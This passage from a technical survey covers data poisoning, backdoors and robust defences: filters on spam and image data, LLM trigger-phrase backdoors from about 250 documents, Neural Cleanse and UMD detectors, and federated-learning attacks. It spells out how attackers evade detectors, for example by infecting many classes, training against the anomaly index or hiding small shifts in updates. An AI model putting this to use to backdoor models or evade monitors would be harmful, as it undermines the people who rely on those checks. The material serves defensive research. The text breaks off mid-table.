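A defender could discard exact duplicates, but Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

#### Three ways to approximate the best attack

The exact problem is intractable, so Koh and colleagues approximated it in three ways.

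The influence attack estimates how a small change in each poisoned point would affect the trained model and the test loss. It moves the points in the direction that most increases the test loss, brings them back inside the limits, and repeats.

The other two attacks begin with decoy parameters, which describe a model that does badly on the test set but fits the good training data fairly well. The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum, looks for poison that makes training produce the decoy. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients from all the examples cancel out. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the good data at the decoy parameters, then find poisoned points that pass the filter and cancel that gradient. For a fixed mix of labels, this is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

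The min-max attack extends the method behind the 2017 bound. It adds points with high loss under the current model but low loss under the decoy. These points draw the model towards the decoy, so their loss ends up too low for the loss filter to catch them. Without the decoy, the loss filter limited the error on the Enron spam dataset to 10.0%.

The table shows the test error with 3% poison against whichever filter worked best. Without poison, the error was 3% on Enron and 12% on IMDB.

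| Attack | Enron | IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

On Enron, 3% poisoned data raised the error by about 21 percentage points. If the defender could train by minimising the number of mistakes, the same poison could add only about three points, at least on the training data, because each poisoned example would count as at most one mistake. The usual losses are unbounded, so one poisoned example can count as much as many mistakes.

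The distance filter was essential, since without it the attacker could change the model arbitrarily. The slab and loss filters each reduced the error by a few percentage points on some datasets, and removing the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters would have made no difference. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights and limits the influence of any single example, often made the results worse because it left the model less able to fit both the small poisoned group and the good data.

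The results also varied by dataset. The influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but had almost no effect on the handwritten 1s and 7s. Koh and colleagues suspected that Enron and IMDB were more vulnerable because they have more features and less clearly separated classes. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later supported part of this explanation with a proof for normally distributed data. A linear classifier is robust if the classes are far apart, the data within each class vary little, and the region where the attacker may place points is small. A filter can shrink that region but cannot increase the distance between the classes.

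### How much the attacker has to know

In these experiments, the attacker sees the clean training set, the test set and the defender's training procedure, which few real attackers could do. Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should hold even against a well-informed attacker. Some attackers choose the test set themselves, for example when they want a classifier to pass everything from one website.

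They tested part of the objection by changing the defender's model without telling the attacker. When the defender used a tenth of the regularisation the attacker expected, the min-max attack still produced 22% error on Enron against the distance filter, but the influence attack produced less than 10%. When the defender used a different loss function or trained less thoroughly, all three attacks still worked against every filter except the loss filter, which removed much of the damage. Keeping the model's details private therefore gives a defender some protection.

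The attacker knew the data in all of these tests. For the distance filter, that probably matters little, because a similar public dataset would give nearly the same class averages and limits. Knowing the test set may matter more, because the attacker builds the decoys partly from test examples and the experiment then measures the damage on the same examples. Enron has 1,035 test emails and 5,116 features, so some of the rise to 24% may be specific to those emails. The IMDB result is based on 25,000 test reviews, though these have even more features.

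### What carries over to median and MAD limits

The filters that Koh and colleagues tested use class averages and a 5% quantile. If a defender kept the distance score but set the limit with a median and a MAD, only the number in the attacker's constraint would change. The filter would still accept points within a ball around the class centre. Because that ball is convex, two distinct points would still be enough for the attack.

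The usual MAD cutoffs set a looser limit than a 5% quantile, which corresponds to a robust z-score of 1.64 on normally distributed scores. In a class with 100 independent normal features, each with a standard deviation of 1, good examples typically lie about 10 from the centre. The quantile puts the limit at 11.2, and a MAD cutoff of 3 puts it at 12.1.

Both limits are far from the centre compared with how much the good data vary in any one direction. If an attacker adds three poisoned points for every hundred good ones, all at the limit in the same direction, the class average moves by 0.32 standard deviations under the quantile and 0.35 under the MAD. If the defender screened only that direction with a cutoff of 3, the shift would be 0.09. The choice of score therefore matters much more here than the choice between a quantile and a MAD.

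The MAD has an advantage when poison is more concentrated. A filter that discards the most distant 5% of a class can't remove all the distant poison if more than 5% of that class is poison. This can happen with only 3% poison overall if an attacker puts all of it into one of two equal classes, where it makes up 5.7% of the class. The poison beyond the 5% quota can then lie at any distance. A median and MAD limit would still reject these points because it has no fixed quota. The attacks above keep every point inside the limits, so they don't exploit this gap.

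Using the median of each feature instead of the class average does not fix the problem of many dimensions. In the example with 100 features, 3% poison along the diagonal moves that median by 0.38, slightly more than it moves the average.

Basing the filter's limits on trusted data helped little on Enron at 3% poison. The attacks raised the error by only a few percentage points less when the attacker used limits based on clean data and ignored how the poison would shift them. Nearly all the damage came from points that would also pass a limit fixed on clean data. The shift mattered more on the handwritten digits at 30% poison, where the influence attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points when the attacker ignored the shift and by 7.5 when the attacker accounted for it.

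### Poison that lies too close

A filter with only an upper limit misses poison that lies unusually close to the data. Beta poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues introduced in 2021, produces such examples. The attacker blends genuine examples of one class into a very typical member of that class, then labels the result as the other class. With enough of these examples in the training data, a linear classifier can't separate the classes.

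In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) noticed that the poisoned examples form a tight cluster near the average of the class they imitate. Their simplest defence flags examples that have the other label but lie too close to that average. Another flags examples whose average distance to their neighbours is too small. With 20% poison, both defences found every poisoned example in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, without flagging any clean ones.

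An upper limit on distance from the class average misses poisoned examples that lie unusually close to that average. Suppose two classes have 100 normal features each and their averages are 5 apart. A good example lies about 10 from its own class average, but a poisoned example at the centre of the other class lies only 5 from the average of the class it is labelled as. Its robust z-score is about −7, so it passes the upper limit, though a rule that ignores the sign would flag it.

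Heavy contamination weakens that rule through masking. If 20% of the examples in a two-class problem are poison and all carry the same label, they make up roughly 30% of the examples with that label. This much poison inflates the MAD and pulls the median towards itself, so its score shrinks to about −3.5. Measuring distances from the class the poison imitates, as Gulciftci and Gursoy do, works better. The poison then scores about −14 with light contamination and still about −7.5 at 30%.

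The perfect results probably overstate how well the defences would work in practice, because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the distance limits that gave the best accuracy, which requires knowing which examples are poisoned. They also left testing against an attacker who knows about the defences to future work. Such an attacker could spread the poisoned points out until their distances looked ordinary, although the points would then resemble plain label flips.

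The effectiveness of the neighbour defence also depends on how much of the dataset is poisoned. The defence compares each example with the nearest 10% of the dataset. If 20% of the dataset is poisoned, all of those neighbours can be poisoned examples in the same cluster, but if only 3% is poisoned, at least seven in ten would be good examples at ordinary distances. The defence might therefore miss the tight clusters in the attacks by Koh and colleagues, even though it is designed to detect that kind of closeness.

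### Medians inside a neural network

Many neural networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts an internal signal's mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. Some systems recompute these statistics on the inputs they receive after training, to adapt to conditions such as fog or a noisy camera. A few malicious inputs can then change how the network classifies the other inputs in the batch. This attack happens after the original training, but it still works because a few values can move a mean.

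In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replaced the mean with the median. They still measured spread by the average of squared distances, but also tried the MAD. In the targeted attacks below, the attacker tries to make the network assign a chosen label to one good image. The attacker knows the network and the defence, and controls 40 of the 200 images in each CIFAR10-C batch and 20 of 200 in each ImageNet-C batch. Both datasets contain deliberately degraded photographs.

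| Centre and spread | CIFAR10-C, error without an attack | CIFAR10-C, attacks that succeed | ImageNet-C, error without an attack | ImageNet-C, attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 14.9% | 83.9% | 66.6% | 97.8% |
| Median and average squared distance | 15.2% | 19.2% | 69.6% | 0.4% |
| Median and MAD | 18.4% | 2.9% | 85.1% | 0.3% |

The median gives most of the protection and does little harm to the network's performance. Adding the MAD gives more protection on CIFAR10-C but makes the network noticeably worse without an attack. On ImageNet-C, the MAD ruins the network's performance and adds almost no protection. Park and colleagues chose the version without the MAD.

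Scaling may explain part of the drop in performance. The paper's formula for the MAD omits the factor 1.4826, so if the MAD directly replaces the standard deviation, normally distributed signals will be 48% too large for the later layers. Skewed or heavy-tailed signals could cause a similar mismatch even with the factor included.

The median also protects less as contamination grows, as its maximum-bias curve would suggest. In batches of 200 images from CIFAR10-C, 7% of attacks succeeded with 10 malicious images and 38% with 80. With ordinary batch normalisation, 22% and 99% succeeded.

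### Filtering by gradient

An example's gradient is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss on that example fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, so an example can harm a model only through its gradient. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) therefore screens gradients instead of features. It trains a model on all the data, applies the spectral filter from the previous section to the examples' gradients, retrains, and repeats.

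In an experiment on spam with 1% poison, Sever had a test error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences tested. The error on clean data was 3%, so the poison more than doubled the error even with Sever.

Clustered poison defeats the nearest-neighbour filter but should be easier for Sever to find, because points that pull the model the same way stand out together. A careful attacker would therefore use a weaker pull. By the previous section's formula, s²/ε, poisoning 3% of the examples can shift the average gradient by 0.17 standard deviations in some direction while at most doubling the variance in that direction. Real gradients vary much more in some directions than in others, which gives an attacker directions in which to hide a shift of that size. Koh and colleagues suggested attacking Sever directly to test its robustness.

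Gradient filters work best against attacks that try to degrade the whole model, since these have to move the average gradient. An attacker who wants one wrong answer, or a backdoor that almost never activates, can leave the average nearly unchanged.

### When the number of poisoned documents matters more than the share

In every calculation so far, damage is a function of the contamination fraction, which can be misleading for language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Some of the training documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

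About 250 such documents were enough to plant the backdoor in models of every size tested, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the effect of the poisoned documents. In a spam filter, by contrast, every good email counteracts the poison. The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. It is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for behaviour more complicated than printing gibberish.

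A contamination fraction this small cannot noticeably move a median or a MAD, so an attacker gains nothing by trying to shift them, and freezing the limits does not help the defender. A filter helps only if the poisoned documents themselves have unusual scores. Gibberish probably does, for example on a measure of text predictability, but fluent text that teaches a different behaviour may not.

Wrongly removing clean documents does little harm in a dataset this large, but missing poisoned ones is serious. If an attack needs only 250 poisoned documents to get past the filter, and the filter catches 90% of them, the attacker has to submit 2,500. That is still less than 0.002% of the largest model's training text.

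## Backdoor detectors that use a MAD cutoff

When poisoned examples are too few or too ordinary for a filter to find, a defender can look for their effect on the trained model instead. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a photograph. An image classifier with a backdoor still labels ordinary photographs correctly, so a defender can't detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy on a test set.

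*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a detector that needs only the finished model and some correctly labelled clean images. Someone who downloads a model or pays another company to train one can therefore use it without seeing the training data.

### How Neural Cleanse finds an infected class

The attacker chooses a target class, and the trigger sends images of any other class there. To make a classifier label every traffic sign as "stop", one would normally have to change a large part of each image. If "stop" is the target of a backdoor, a patch no larger than the trigger is enough. The detector looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach in this way:

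1. Choose a class, and search for a mask and a pattern that send clean images of other classes to it. The mask gives each pixel a number from 0, which leaves the pixel alone, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern.
2. Keep the mask small by minimising the loss for the chosen class plus λ times the sum of the mask's values. Adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in the chosen class.
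3. Repeat the search for every class and record the size of each mask.
4. Divide each size's distance from the median size by the scaled MAD. The result, called the anomaly index, is the robust z-score without its sign.
5. Flag any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

*Neural Cleanse* tested six infected models that recognise digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and none of the matching clean models reached 2. On traffic signs, the real trigger was a square of 16 pixels, and the search recovered a mask of size 14.7 in the same place.

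The recovered trigger can also be used to repair a backdoored model. Wang and colleagues stamped it on clean images, kept the correct labels and trained each model a little further with these images. The attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time before this extra training and at most 6.7% of the time afterwards.

### What an index above 2 means

*Neural Cleanse* states that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and later papers repeat this claim. The claim confuses the chance that a clean value stays under the cutoff, which is about 95% for normally distributed data, with the chance that a value over the cutoff is infected.

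Suppose mask sizes are normally distributed and independent across classes. A clean class then crosses the cutoff with probability 2.3%, half the two-sided rate of 4.6%, because only small masks count. A clean model with k classes has at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − 0.023)ᵏ, which is 21% for 10 classes and 63% for 43.

Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor and the detector catches all of them. Out of 10,000 models with ten classes each, it flags the 100 backdoored ones and about 2,000 clean ones, so a flagged model has roughly a 5% chance of having a backdoor.

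Real mask sizes are not normally distributed, which can raise or lower the false alarm rate. A mask size cannot be negative, so the largest possible index for a small mask is the median divided by the scaled MAD. If the scaled MAD is more than half the median, that index is below the cutoff of 2, and the detector cannot flag any class, even one with a mask size of zero. But with only ten classes, the MAD's small-sample bias produces extra false alarms.

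The false-alarm rate was hard to predict in the original results. In an infected face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the detector flagged 23 uninfected ones. Wang and colleagues argued that these classes really were easier to reach, so the warning was useful. However, a calculation based on the normal distribution predicts about 29 false alarms from chance alone. For another infected face-recognition model with 2,622 classes, the same calculation predicts about 60 false alarms, but the detector raised only one.

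### A limit that depends on the number of comparisons

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, point out that a cutoff of 2 suits a single comparison in which both large and small values count. They replace it with

limit = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

where Φ⁻¹ gives normal quantiles, N is the number of presumably clean values and β is the acceptable chance that any of them crosses the limit. This is a one-sided version of Davies and Gather's cutoff for a whole sample. The table applies it to Neural Cleanse, with one mask per class and β at 5%.

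| Classes | Clean models flagged at a cutoff of 2, if sizes are normal | Limit for a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 1,283 | over 99.9% | 3.94 |

The infected class in the face model with 1,283 classes had an index of about 3.9, so the adjusted limit would narrowly miss it.

UMD also compares ordered pairs of classes, such as "cat to dog", instead of single classes, because an attacker can give each source class its own target. If every class is a target, no single class stands out. UMD searches for a separate trigger for each pair, then measures how often that trigger also moves images from another pair's source class to that other pair's target class. Triggers should work across pairs that share a real backdoor, so UMD groups pairs whose triggers work on each other.

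In its last step, UMD compares the group of suspected pairs with all the other pairs. It takes the reciprocal of each trigger's size, so that small triggers give large values and the score has no upper bound. It computes the median and the MAD only from pairs outside the group, so the suspected pairs cannot escape detection by shifting these statistics. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, and the detection threshold is about 3.2.

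Xiang and colleagues compared the two detectors on 10 clean models per dataset and on 10 or 20 infected models for each kind of attack. Imagenette is a set of photographs in 10 classes.

| | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | GTSRB traffic signs (43 classes) | Imagenette (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models flagged, Neural Cleanse | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Clean models flagged, UMD | 10% | 10% | 20% |
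| Attacks with one target class detected, Neural Cleanse | 55% | 85% | 85% |
| Attacks with one target class detected, UMD | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Attacks on every class detected, Neural Cleanse | 30% | 35% | 15% |
| Attacks on every class detected, UMD | 95% | 100% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged clean models more often than models in which every class was a target. UMD did much better, though its false alarm rate was above the intended 5%. This is partly because UMD runs two searches, one for patches and one for faint changes spread over the image, and flags a model if either search does. Two independent searches at 5% each would flag nearly 10% of clean models.

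The adjusted limit probably contributes less to these results than the transfer test. When Xiang and colleagues left out that test and applied a MAD detector to all the pairs on CIFAR-10, it flagged all ten clean models, and changing the confidence level did not fix this. Some pairs of classes are naturally so similar that a tiny change turns one into the other, so their trigger sizes are outliers even without a backdoor.

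### Hiding an infected class

Neural Cleanse assumes that most classes are uninfected, but its anomaly index fails well before half of them are infected. Suppose clean mask sizes are normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and every infected class has a mask of size 15. A single infected class among many has an index of about 4.3. As the share of infected classes grows, the small masks pull the median down and inflate the MAD, so the index falls to 2.8 when 20% of classes are infected, 2.0 at 30%, and 1.1 at 40%.

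The measured limits in *Neural Cleanse* are similar. Detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes (19%) were infected. It worked with up to 29% of classes infected in the large face model, 30% in the handwritten-digit model and 37% in a smaller face model. In the traffic-sign model, the search still recovered a correct trigger for each infected class, and the infected classes had smaller masks than the others. Only the outlier test failed, so a person looking at the recovered triggers could still have noticed them.

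Larger triggers have a similar effect because they need larger masks. On traffic signs, the index fell below 2 once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. In the large face model, the detector found triggers that covered up to 39% of the image. Wang and colleagues explain that models with more classes usually need larger changes to reach an uninfected class, so an infected class can stand out even with a larger trigger.

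A trigger can also be large but hard to see. Blending a faint pattern into a whole 32 × 32 image at 7.5% strength corresponds to a mask with 0.075 at every pixel and a total size of 77. At 2.5% strength, the size is 26. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) tested blends of both strengths on CIFAR-10, one at a time. A defence based on Neural Cleanse cut the success rate of the fainter blend from 99.9% to 2.5% but had no effect on the stronger one. Size does not fully explain the difference, because the defence also failed to stop a patch of only four pixels.

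An attacker who supplies the finished model has more options, because they control its training. They can add the detector's own measurement to the quantity that training minimises:

loss on clean images + loss on images with the trigger + penalty for an unusual index

A low penalty requires either a larger minimal mask for the target class or smaller ones for the other classes. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2020) used this approach against detectors that examine a network's internal signals, training the model so that its signals for clean and poisoned inputs were hard to tell apart. An attacker who can only contribute training data has less control over such measurements.

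Two other attacks exploit the search for triggers. An attacker can use a trigger that works only on images of certain classes, which a search over all images can miss. Searching each pair of classes separately solves this but multiplies the computation by the number of classes. An attacker can also plant several triggers for one target. When Wang and colleagues planted nine squares in different positions, one round found and removed only one of them, but three rounds reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

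### Screening examples with the same index

Other researchers have applied the index to training examples instead of classes. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied a network that identifies how a radio signal encodes data. Their attacker rotated the phase of some signals of one type and labelled them as another. Poisoning 100 signals, 10% of the total, made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time at every noise level.

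The defence applied the index to the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which the network uses to make its final decision. It took the cutoff of 2 and the 95% claim from Neural Cleanse, although Neural Cleanse's index measures trigger sizes. With 480 poisoned signals per label, the values for poisoned signals grew. With 48 per label, the difference between clean and poisoned signals was not statistically significant.

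Since 48 outliers should distort the limits less than 480 would, the poor result suggests that their values were not unusual enough to be flagged. If so, a more robust estimate of spread would not help.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu had more success with clustering. They reduced the internal signals to two or three dimensions and trained a second classifier to separate clean from poisoned ones. Its accuracy was above 98% when 80 signals were poisoned. But it learned from signals already labeled as clean or poisoned, and a defender who had those labels would not need a detector, so the comparison with the MAD is unfair.

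*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) applies the index to data from 100 simulated vehicles. Each vehicle trains a model to recognise messages from a denial-of-service attack, which floods the network, and shares the model with its neighbours. The attacker changes the position in some malicious messages to (0, 0) and labels them benign, so that any later malicious message with that position will pass as benign.

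The defence computes the index for the two position coordinates, removes messages with an index above 2, and trains on the rest. Demir and colleagues report that it improved detection of malicious messages by 38.8% compared with no defence, averaged over all the attack strengths they tried. They do not say whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points.

The baseline is weak, because almost any filter that removes some of the poison would beat no defence. The test also favoured the defender, since the screen covered only the two features, out of 22, that the attacker changed. Demir and colleagues don't report the screen's false alarm rate. If the coordinates were normal and independent, a cutoff of 2 on each would remove 9% of clean messages.

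They did not test an attacker who adapts to the screen. Such an attacker could choose a position near the median, which would pass the screen and shrink the MAD.

### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

The vehicle screen used features chosen in advance. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) instead uses the data to choose which direction to examine, as the spectral filter does. For each class, the method takes the model's internal signals for all the training examples with that label and finds the direction in which they vary most. It removes the examples furthest from the class average along that direction, then retrains the model. The model classifies poisoned examples by their trigger and genuine ones by their content, so their signals often form two groups.

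If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the averages of the poisoned and clean examples are D apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them. The method works if that line becomes the direction of largest variance. Suppose 9% of a class is poisoned, and clean examples have a standard deviation of 1 along that line but 3 in some other direction. The method then works only if the averages are more than about 10 apart. At a smaller distance, it ranks examples by a natural difference, such as the colour of the background, and removes the wrong ones.

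SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses this weakness. It uses robust methods to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples, then rescales the signals so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the example, all the clean variances become 1. A gap of 5, which the original method would miss, now gives a variance of about 3 along the line between the groups and clearly stands out.

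The rescaling depends on an accurate covariance estimate, which requires many examples per class. Both methods also require a rough estimate of how much of the data is poisoned to set how many examples to remove. Neither helps if the attacker has made the poisoned signals resemble clean ones, because the poisoned examples then don't form a separate group.

### Several attacks at once

Researchers have usually tested detectors against one backdoor at a time, but a dataset collected from the internet may contain data poisoned by several attackers. Alex and colleagues planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 and six in GTSRB, each with a different trigger and target class. About 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the GTSRB images were poisoned. Each model learned all of its backdoors fairly well and lost little accuracy on clean images.

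The table gives the average success rate of the attacks after each defence. BaDLoss is the defence that Alex and colleagues developed.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, one attack | CIFAR-10, seven attacks | GTSRB, one attack | GTSRB, six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 81% | 74% | 89% |
| Neural Cleanse | 56% | 81% | 10% | 89% |
| Spectral signatures | 22% | 46% | 51% | 81% |
| BaDLoss | 4% | 8% | 33% | 10% |

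Against several attacks, Neural Cleanse gave the same results as no defence, presumably because it flagged nothing. Alex and colleagues suggest that enough infected classes lower the median mask size until none of them looks unusual. This explanation fits CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten classes were targets. It is less convincing for GTSRB, where six of the 43 classes (14%) were targets, which should have moved the median and the MAD only moderately. Planting many backdoors may also have changed the mask sizes of the other classes.

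Spectral signatures stopped some of the attacks on CIFAR-10, but three still succeeded more than 90% of the time. One of the three used only 25 poisoned images, about 0.5% of its target class. So few images probably add too little variance to determine the main direction of variance.

On GTSRB, the problem may be that the defence removed a fixed 15% of the examples. If that quota applied within each class, it would have been too small, because GTSRB has many small classes. A blending attack that poisoned 1% of the dataset added about 390 images to its target class. In a class of average size, those images would make up 30% of the examples, so the defence could remove at most half of them.

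BaDLoss compares each training example with 250 images known to be clean, instead of comparing the examples with each other. It records how the model's loss on each example changes during training and measures how far that pattern is from the patterns of the clean images. This can detect both poisoned examples that are easier to learn than clean ones and those that are harder. BaDLoss then removes the 40% of examples whose patterns are farthest from the clean ones and retrains the model.

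That quota means discarding at least a third of the clean images. With several attacks, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.8% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.1% to 94.8% on GTSRB. Alex and colleagues warn that rare classes may suffer most. One attack on GTSRB still succeeded 49% of the time. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the defence could choose the trigger and the number of poisoned images so that the losses follow the clean pattern, but they did not test this.

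## Manipulated model updates in distributed training

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates to produce the next model. Because the server never receives the training examples, it cannot screen them and can only compare the updates, each of which may contain millions of numbers.

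Researchers call a participant Byzantine if malice or a fault could make it send anything at all. A single Byzantine participant can ruin an ordinary average.

### Rules for combining updates

The simplest robust rule is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately. Coordinate-wise trimming takes the trimmed mean instead. Under both rules, small errors add up across parameters.

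Krum compares whole updates instead. Suppose there are n participants and the server expects at most m attackers. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours. It then uses only the update with the smallest total. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several updates with the smallest totals.

Krum is meant to exclude updates that are far from the others, but in many dimensions honest updates are also far from each other. Suppose the honest values of each of d parameters vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2d, while the squared distance from an honest update to the true average is about d. An attacker can therefore submit the average plus a shift of length s, and this update will be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other as long as s² is less than d. With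 a million parameters, the attacker could shift one parameter by almost 1,000 standard deviations, or every parameter by almost one.

Bulyan, a later rule, tries to close this gap by combining the two approaches. It uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2m updates, then, for each parameter, averages the selected values nearest the median. This averaging removes a huge change to one parameter but not small changes to all of them.

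### A small shift in every parameter

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. Honest participants train on different examples, so their updates vary. The attackers all send the same update, which differs in every parameter from the honest average by a small multiple of the standard deviation. They can estimate the average and standard deviation from the updates their own devices would honestly have sent, so they don't need to see the honest participants' updates.

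The size of the shift depends on how many participants the attackers need on their side. Suppose 24 of 50 participants are attackers. A majority is 26, so the attackers control the median of a parameter if at least two honest participants have values even further out in the same direction. There are 26 honest participants, so the attackers choose a value that 24 of them, or 92.3%, should fall below. For normally distributed values, this is 1.43 standard deviations above the average. In general, the attackers need

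s = (n/2 + 1, rounded down) − m

honest participants further out, and the permitted shift in standard deviations is

z = Φ⁻¹((n − m − s)/(n − m))

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula in this form. The 2019 preprint by Baruch and colleagues instead uses (n − s)/n, which counts the attackers as if they were honest and yields 1.75 for the same example. The smaller figure, 1.43, is more realistic because at least two of the 26 honest values lie beyond it about 60% of the time, but beyond 1.75 only 28% of the time.

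| Participants | Attackers | Honest participants needed further out | Permitted shift | Shift by the preprint's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 40 | 11 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 20 | 31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

In a large group, the fraction in the formula becomes 1/(2(1 − ε)), and z then equals the median's worst-case shift under Huber contamination. The attackers can therefore shift the median as far with ordinary-looking values as with enormous ones.

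Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 participants on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, their model classified 59.6% of the test images correctly. In one experiment, 20% of the participants shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. In another, 24% planted a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image, and kept their updates within about 0.2 standard deviations of the average.

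| Server's rule | Share of accuracy lost to the shift | Approximate accuracy left | Images with the trigger that the backdoor captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% | 81% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% | 84% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% | 95% |

Every robust rule did worse than the plain average. When 20% of the participants shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. Krum uses a single participant's update, so if it picks an attacker's, the model receives the full shift. When every participant shifted by one standard deviation, accuracy fell to 20.9%, almost the same as under Krum with 20% attackers. Krum therefore probably picked an attacker's update in nearly every round.

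Plain averaging is still unsafe. Baruch and colleagues point out that one attacker could send an enormous update in case the server uses averaging, while the others use the small shift. On handwritten digits, a larger shift also planted the backdoor under plain averaging.

The experiments used larger shifts than the formula permits. With 12 attackers among 51 participants, the formula permits a shift of 0.36, but the 12 attackers used a shift of 1.5 on handwritten digits. The results therefore show that Krum and trimming can fail even when the attackers do not control the median. In accepting the paper, NeurIPS (2019) called the attack effective across a wide range of settings but noted that some of the defeated rules may still be robust in the setting they were designed for.

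A shift of a fraction of a standard deviation matters because it accumulates when repeated in the same direction over many rounds, while the noise in honest updates mostly cancels out. Özfatura and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the attackers' shifts in consecutive rounds, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. When they reversed the sign of the shift every other round, the model trained normally.

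### Attacks fitted to the server's rule

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) shows how attackers who know the server's rule can design updates to exploit it. Against Krum, they start with an honest update and change it in a harmful direction, searching for a version that Krum will still select. The other attackers send near copies of that update so that it has close neighbours.

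The attackers target the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and median by sending values three to four standard deviations from the average, in the harmful direction. The trimmed mean discards these values, but it also discards honest values from the other side. With 20% attackers, every parameter shifts by 0.42 standard deviations under the trimmed mean (with 20% trimmed at each end) and by 0.32 under the median.

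Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) includes two attacks that work without knowledge of the aggregation rule. In Min-Max, the attackers shift their common update as far as possible while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between two honest updates. In Min-Sum, they instead cap the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates at the largest such sum for any honest update. A server that checks only these distances would therefore not detect the malicious update. With independent normal parameters, both limits allow a shift of about one standard deviation per parameter, more than three times what *A Little Is Enough* allows with 20% attackers.

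### XFED and attackers who do not coordinate

These attacks require the attackers to agree on an update every round. In a system with a million phones, that could mean coordinating 200,000 of them. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) asked whether infected devices could do as much damage without communicating. In their attack, each infected device computes an honest update from its own data, then adds a vector of length μ in the opposite direction.

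The difficulty is choosing μ without seeing anyone else's update. The devices do see the global model in every round, so each one records how much every parameter changed between rounds. It computes the median and the MAD of those changes for each parameter, and sets μ to the length of the vector

median + λ × MAD

The MAD rule therefore helps the attacker estimate how large a deviation the server will accept. Mouri and colleagues take an upper limit for λ from Iglewicz and Hoaglin's cutoff of 3.5, which equals 5.19 raw MADs. In their tests they set λ to 4, which equals a cutoff of about 2.7 on Iglewicz and Hoaglin's scale. Changes in the global model only roughly indicate the spread of individual updates, because averaging cancels much of the difference between participants. However, the attack doesn't need a precise estimate, and values of λ from 2 to 10 all had a measurable effect.

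The table shows results for handwritten digits with 100 participants, 20 of them attackers. The last four columns give the loss in accuracy, in percentage points. Fang and colleagues' attack has no version for three of the defences.

| Server's rule | Accuracy without an attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Fang and colleagues | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
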